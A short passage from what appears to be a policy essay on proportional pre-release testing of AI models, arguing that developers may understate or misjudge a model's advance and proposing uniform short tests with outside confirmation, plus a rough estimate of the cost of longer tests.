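Proportional testing works only if someone correctly judges how large an advance each model is. A developer under pressure to release has a reason to call a large advance a minor update, and even an honest developer may misjudge a model, as Haiku 5.5's unexpectedly good result on RNA sequences suggests. A sensible rule would therefore require the same short set of tests for every model, use the results to decide which models need longer tests, and have someone outside the company confirm that decision.

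That still leaves some risk of error. If the short tests wrongly cleared one frontier model in ten, the hypothetical company would release an undertested one about every five years. Doubling the short tests to 10 days would add 40 days of testing a year, which would be worthwhile if it prevented most of those mistakes.
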